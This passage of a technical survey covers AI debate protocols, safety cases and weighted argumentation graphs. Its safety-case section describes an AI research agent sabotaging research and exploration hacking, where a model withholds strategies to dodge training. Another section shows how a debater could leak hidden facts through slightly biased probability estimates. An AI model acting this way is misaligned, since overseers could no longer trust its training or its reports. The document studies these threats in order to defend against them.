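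This protocol has better guarantees than prover-estimator debate. The guarantees hold for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob's reply may need to depend on hers. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training easier.

The protocol also handles a sincerely mistaken debater well. Bob does not need to know which subclaims are false, so his misconceptions do not matter as long as he follows the rules. A mistaken Alice is as likely to lose as a lying one, because the theorem concerns only whether her answer is correct. However, she can also lose with a correct answer if she is wrong about a subclaim. The judge must still decide the final questions correctly, so a misconception that the judge shares with Alice can survive.

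Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ, so delicate arguments still require many judgements to check.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so how much of the transcript a person has to read matters more than its total length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript combined that the judge must read to decide correctly.

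Suppose the answer comes from a circuit with a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob chose, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Three more bits give Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

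The paper then applies this method to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step of the computation the judge would have done, and Bob points to an error in it. The paper proves that for any question an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. In general, the judge cannot do much better. If the answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit question, for example, the judge must read at least 20 bits under any protocol.

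This theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also counts bits, which can be a poor measure of human effort because a person may need an hour to understand what one disputed bit means.

### The assumptions behind a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline what one would need if a developer relied on debate. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre, and the main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research. The developer would have to defend four claims:

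- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy.
- In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because training continues.
- The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The protocols in this section mainly support the second claim. For the first, a developer can observe that further training brings little improvement, but the debaters may only have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help and a very different strategy would. Buhl and colleagues note that equilibria are easy to compute in games small enough to list every strategy, but they consider this weak evidence about neural networks, whose strategies nobody can list.

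Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that training would reward, so that training does not reinforce it. For example, a debater might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The safety case needs evidence that this has not happened, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get it.

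The second claim depends on stability and on good human judgement. Random errors by judges should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones do not. A model would also have to judge most debates in place of people, and it could misrepresent what they would say. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to try next.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent just as a lie does. This definition suits the aim of limiting harm, but it also requires the agent to know enough to be right. They tolerate occasional errors only where a few can do little damage, and they conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

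### What else the judge learns

Even if the verdict is always correct, the debaters can usually choose among several true arguments for it. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms an impression of who is responsible, a question nobody has debated.

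They show how much a debater can communicate in this way in the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate. Alice estimates each probability from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. She can therefore reveal a hidden fact by shifting all her reports slightly up if it is true and slightly down if it is false. If each shift is smaller than 1/(16d), it hardly affects her chance of winning. But the information adds up over the debate, and the total is at least proportional to the square of the shift times the number of steps. With d = 150, the limit on each shift is about 0.0004, and the hidden fact could become fairly clear after several million steps.

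As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over the last W steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, while a constant shift remains. With W = 100, Bob can detect shifts a tenth as large as he could from a single step. They prove that an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who makes detectable shifts wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, because a challenge now involves W steps instead of one. The check catches only persistent shifts in one direction, so a debater could still choose which true evidence about the bridge to present.

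## Argument graphs evaluated by a formula

In an argument graph, a fixed rule computes which arguments to accept once someone has written them down, so the outcome doesn't depend on how well each side plays, as it does in a debate game. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to make precise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best," and laid the basis for most of these rules.

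### Attack and defence

Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The calculation does not use the arguments' content. A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks every attacker of that argument. Even the empty set therefore defends an argument that has no attackers.

The most cautious set to accept is the grounded extension. To find it, we start with the empty set and repeatedly replace it with all the arguments it defends, until nothing changes. In the earlier example, a witness saw the suspect (A), the witness was not wearing her glasses (B), and she was wearing contact lenses (C). We can add a fourth argument, that her optician has no record of ever selling her lenses (D). D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A.

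1. The empty set defends only D, which has no attacker.
2. The set {D} defends D and also B, because D attacks B's only attacker.
3. The set {B, D} defends B and D again, so the procedure stops.

A stays out of the set because no argument in the set attacks B. Without D, the same rule accepted A and C, so adding D reversed every earlier verdict.

The procedure always ends on a finite graph, because every step except the last adds at least one argument and no step removes one. Arguments are never removed because if a set defends an argument, any larger set containing that set defends it too. The result is unique because no step involves a choice. Dung also proves that the resulting set never contains two arguments that attack each other.

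Arguments in this framework have no weights, so a single unanswered false argument can cause another to be rejected, however good the evidence for it. If D is false because the optician lost some records, A is still rejected even though it is true.

The grounded extension can also be empty. If C and D attack each other, every argument has an attacker, so the procedure accepts none of them. Dung's less cautious alternative is a preferred extension, a conflict-free set that defends all its members and cannot be enlarged without losing these properties. Here there are two, {A, C} and {B, D}. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, but someone may have to choose between several.

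A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves nothing undecided. Some graphs have no stable extension. For example, if three arguments attack one another in a circle, a conflict-free set can contain at most one of them, and that one attacks only one of the other two. Dung's example is a love triangle in which each of three people prefers the next, so any couple breaks up when one partner leaves for the third person. He argues that nothing is wrong with such a graph, since it correctly describes a situation with no stable solution. If a finite graph has no cycles, the grounded extension is also the only preferred and the only stable one.

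### Strengths between 0 and 1

Later rules give each argument a base score between 0 and 1 and allow support as well as attack. A common one is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe it in two steps. The first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number,

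a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

and does the same for its supporters to get s. If there are no attackers or no supporters, the number is 0. The second step moves the argument's base score, v₀, down or up:

- v₀ − v₀(a − s), if a is at least as large as s;
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a), if s is larger.

Suppose the false claim that a town's tap water is free of lead starts with a score of 0.5. It is supported by a false argument that last week's test found no lead, which scores 0.9, and attacked by a true argument that several houses still have lead pipes, which scores 0.6. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.65, so a system that accepts anything above 0.5 accepts it.

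Now someone adds the argument that last week's samples came from another town. This argument has a strength of 0.8 and attacks the supporter. The supporter's strength falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18, and the claim's falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.29. The table shows how other changes to the original graph affect the false claim.

| Change to the original graph | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|
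| None | 0.65 |
| Attack on the supporter with strength 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Attack on the supporter with strength 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Claim starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 0.44 |
| False supporter scores 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 0.50 |

The formula makes no errors in any of these rows. Whether the system rejects the claim depends on the starting scores and on whether anyone supplies the missing attack with a strength above one third.

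A supporter with a score of 1 makes s equal to 1. Since a can never exceed 1, no number of direct attacks can then push the claim below its base score unless the supporter itself is also attacked. For example, a claim that starts at 0.5 and faces five true attackers of strength 0.6 still ends at 0.505. A model that gives its own hallucination a score of 1 would therefore protect any claim the hallucination supports from direct attacks.

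*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) compares several formulas, including the quadratic energy model. This model gives different results because it adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. If the difference is E, the argument's strength moves E²/(1 + E²) of the way towards 1 when E is positive, or towards 0 when E is negative. The five attackers would then reduce the claim's strength to 0.10. In the original water example, the claim would end at 0.54, or at 0.499 after the attack on the supporter. But adding strengths also lets five false attackers outweigh one good argument.

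### Graphs with cycles

In a finite graph without cycles, at least one argument has no incoming arrow and keeps its base score. The calculation can then move on to arguments whose attackers and supporters all have final strengths. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) proves that, for a broad class of formulas, the strengths always converge on such graphs. Potyka shows that a single pass is enough.

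A graph with a cycle has no such starting point, so the usual method starts from the base scores and repeatedly recalculates all the strengths. Suppose two arguments attack each other and both have a base score of 1. DF-QuAD gives each of them 1 minus the other's previous strength, so both alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If both base scores are 0.9, the oscillations shrink and both strengths settle at about 0.47.

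The strengths can also fail to settle when no score is 1. In Potyka's example, two arguments start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. After one round the strengths are 0.18 and 0.82, after two they are 0.96 and 0.04, and the swings keep growing. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that every formula that adds up strengths and meets their basic conditions has some graph on which the strengths never settle.

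One remedy is to weaken arguments' influence on one another. For DF-QuAD, dividing this influence by a number κ guarantees convergence if at most κ arrows point at any argument and all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. But with κ = 3, a false claim that starts at 0.9 can never fall below 0.6, whatever the arguments against it. Potyka describes this as a loss of open-mindedness. A formula by Mossakowski and Neuhaus converges for every graph because it counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, but it can never change an argument's strength by more than 0.25.

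Potyka instead moves each strength only part of the way to its new value in each round. If the two arguments with base scores of 1 move halfway, both go to 0.5 and stay there. In his example, the strengths still oscillate when they move 0.8 of the way, but settle when they move 0.5 of the way. He had no proof that small enough steps always work, but no counterexample was known either. Many researchers exclude cycles, as *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) does. Their graphs then can't include two arguments that attack each other, as happens when two agents directly contradict each other.

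### Language models that write the graph

In the argumentative language models of Freedman and colleagues, a single language model supplies both the arguments and their scores. Given a claim, it writes one argument for and one against, and scores each from 0% to 100%. The claim starts with a strength of either 0.5 or the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final strength, and the claim counts as true if that is above 0.5. Because these graphs are trees, the strengths always settle on fixed values.

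The researchers tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage accuracy, averaged over the models.

| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Model's estimate that the claim is true | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
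| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| Graph, claim starts at the model's estimate | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning. That holds only when the claim's starting score is the model's own estimate, and the graph is then almost exactly as accurate as that estimate alone. The arguments raise accuracy by about one point on the first two sets and lower it by one on the third. When the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy is 5 to 7 points below that of a direct answer.

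A larger graph, in which the model also wrote an argument for and against each of its first two arguments, made little difference. When the claim's starting score was 0.5, average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points but stayed about 5 points below that of a direct answer. When the starting score was the model's own estimate, accuracy fell by less than a point on every set. The model could have used this second layer to attack its own false supporting arguments, but a model that is wrong about a claim may fail to generate the objection to it, or may give the objection a low score.

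Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* that simply asking the model for a score worked better than considerably more complex methods. The scores are therefore still subject to any faults in the model's stated confidence.

The stronger case for these graphs is that people can inspect and correct them. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but here a formula computes the verdict from the arguments and their scores. In one example, the system rejected a true claim because a fallacious argument against it had a score of 0.9. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the verdict changed to true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes an interactive system in which users can make such corrections. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score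 of an argument that favours the claim never weakens the claim. This guarantee also applies when the user is mistaken, so a person who shares the model's misconception can make the result worse.

### Trained scores and better starting points

Because DF-QuAD is a formula, researchers can also train the scores through it, adjusting them to make the computed verdicts match known answers. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-8B. Claims can be true, false or uncertain, and every claim starts at 0.5, so the model's opinion of the claim cannot determine the verdict. On 750 claims, accuracy rose from 58.5% with untrained scores to 67.7% with the trained version that did best in validation. The model's direct answers were right 63.5% of the time before training and 65.9% after.

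The gain depended on the details of training, since three other trained versions scored only 58% to 59%. On a second set of 1,746 real-world claims, the version that did best on the first set averaged 46.0% over the three labels, compared with 40.6% for untrained scores and 48.5% for the best model trained to answer directly. Training the model to write better arguments helped less than training the scores.

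In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested argument graphs on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real discussions, such as whether a reply changed a forum user's mind or which side won a court case. The newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.4% of the time when it answered directly, and a vote among five of its answers was right 76.4% of the time. The original argumentative method, with the claim at 0.5, was right 65.7% of the time.

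The paper's own method reached 78.4% accuracy. It writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and sets the claim's starting score to an estimate from a second model, which returns probabilities instead of text. That second model was right 77.0% of the time by itself, so the graph added 1.4 points. The gain came mostly from questions on which the second model was unsure. Where that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

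Han and colleagues also gave the finished graph, with all its scores, to a language model and asked for a verdict. The model's verdict was right 75.1% of the time, 3.3 points less than the formula's. The classifier built by He also did better than a language model at deciding when to overrule a majority in a debate. Once the arguments exist, a simple calculation may weigh them better than a model that reads them. However, the questions are about which side prevailed, so an answer can count as correct even if that side was wrong.

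For fact-checking, Han and colleagues return to Dung's rule. They treat each document from a web search as an argument, and when two contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. One question asked whether a spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the text of the same report said that vomiting had caused a tear. The text scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the rule accepted the text, and the model changed its answer from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no". If the headline had scored higher, it would have attacked the correct explanation.

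With ten documents per question, this method raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on a set of questions with conflicting sources. On two other sets it lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 1.0 points. In 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the set, the rule accepted every document and so filtered nothing out.

### Merging the graphs of several agents

Several agents can pool their arguments in one graph. *MArgE* (2025) does this to check a claim, combining argument trees from different language models. Pooling is useful when one agent knows the missing attack. In the water example, only one agent needs to know where the samples came from. It doesn't have to persuade the agents who believed the false supporting argument, whereas in a peer debate it would.

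Pooling can also count one mistake several times. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one false supporter and one true attacker, each scored 0.6. These cancel out, and the claim stays at 0.5. If three copies of a model each contribute the same false supporter in different words, DF-QuAD combines them into a support score of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and the claim rises to 0.67. The formula treats paraphrases as separate reasons, so someone has to remove duplicates before applying it.

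Agents may also share one graph of attacks and still disagree about which arguments to accept. Each agent can then label every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Under Rahwan and Tohmé's conditions for a consistent labelling, an agent accepts an argument exactly when it rejects all its attackers, and rejects an argument exactly when it accepts at least one of its attackers.

A majority vote on each argument can violate these conditions. Suppose two arguments attack the conclusion that a flight can leave, one about a storm and one about a faulty engine. Each has a counterargument that an agent may accept instead.

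| | Storm on the route | Engine is faulty | Flight can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Agent 2 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Agent 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Majority | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority rejects both objections to the flight and still decides against it. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad et al., 2014) confirms that voting argument by argument cannot guarantee a consistent result. It also proves that, for several sets of desirable conditions, no aggregation rule can meet every condition in the set.

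Caminada and Pigozzi (2011), in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, give up majority rule to keep consistency. Their sceptical method keeps a label only if all agents agree on it. The credulous method keeps "accepted" or "rejected" if at least one agent chose it and none chose the opposite. If the remaining labels no longer justify a label, both methods change it to "undecided". The super-credulous method starts from the credulous result and fills in further labels that follow from it.

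These methods produce a group labelling that is consistent and compatible with every agent's own labelling. Pigozzi's *Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* defines a compatible labelling as one that never accepts an argument that an agent rejects, or rejects one that an agent accepts. No agent therefore has to defend the opposite of its own view. However, the group may decide very little. In the flight example, both the sceptical and the credulous method leave every argument undecided.

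How much harm a confidently wrong agent can do depends on whether the agents' views are combined by the sceptical or the credulous method. Awad and colleagues describe a murder case in which evidence that the suspect was at the crime scene conflicts with evidence that he was at a party. The crime-scene evidence also attacks the presumption of innocence. Suppose he really was at the party, but one of three agents is sure he was at the scene. If the other two accept the party evidence, the mistaken agent cannot impose its view under either method, but it blocks the correct conclusion and leaves everything undecided. If the other two are undecided, the sceptical method still reaches no verdict, but the credulous method adopts the mistaken agent's whole labelling and rejects the presumption of innocence, because no other agent contradicts that labelling.
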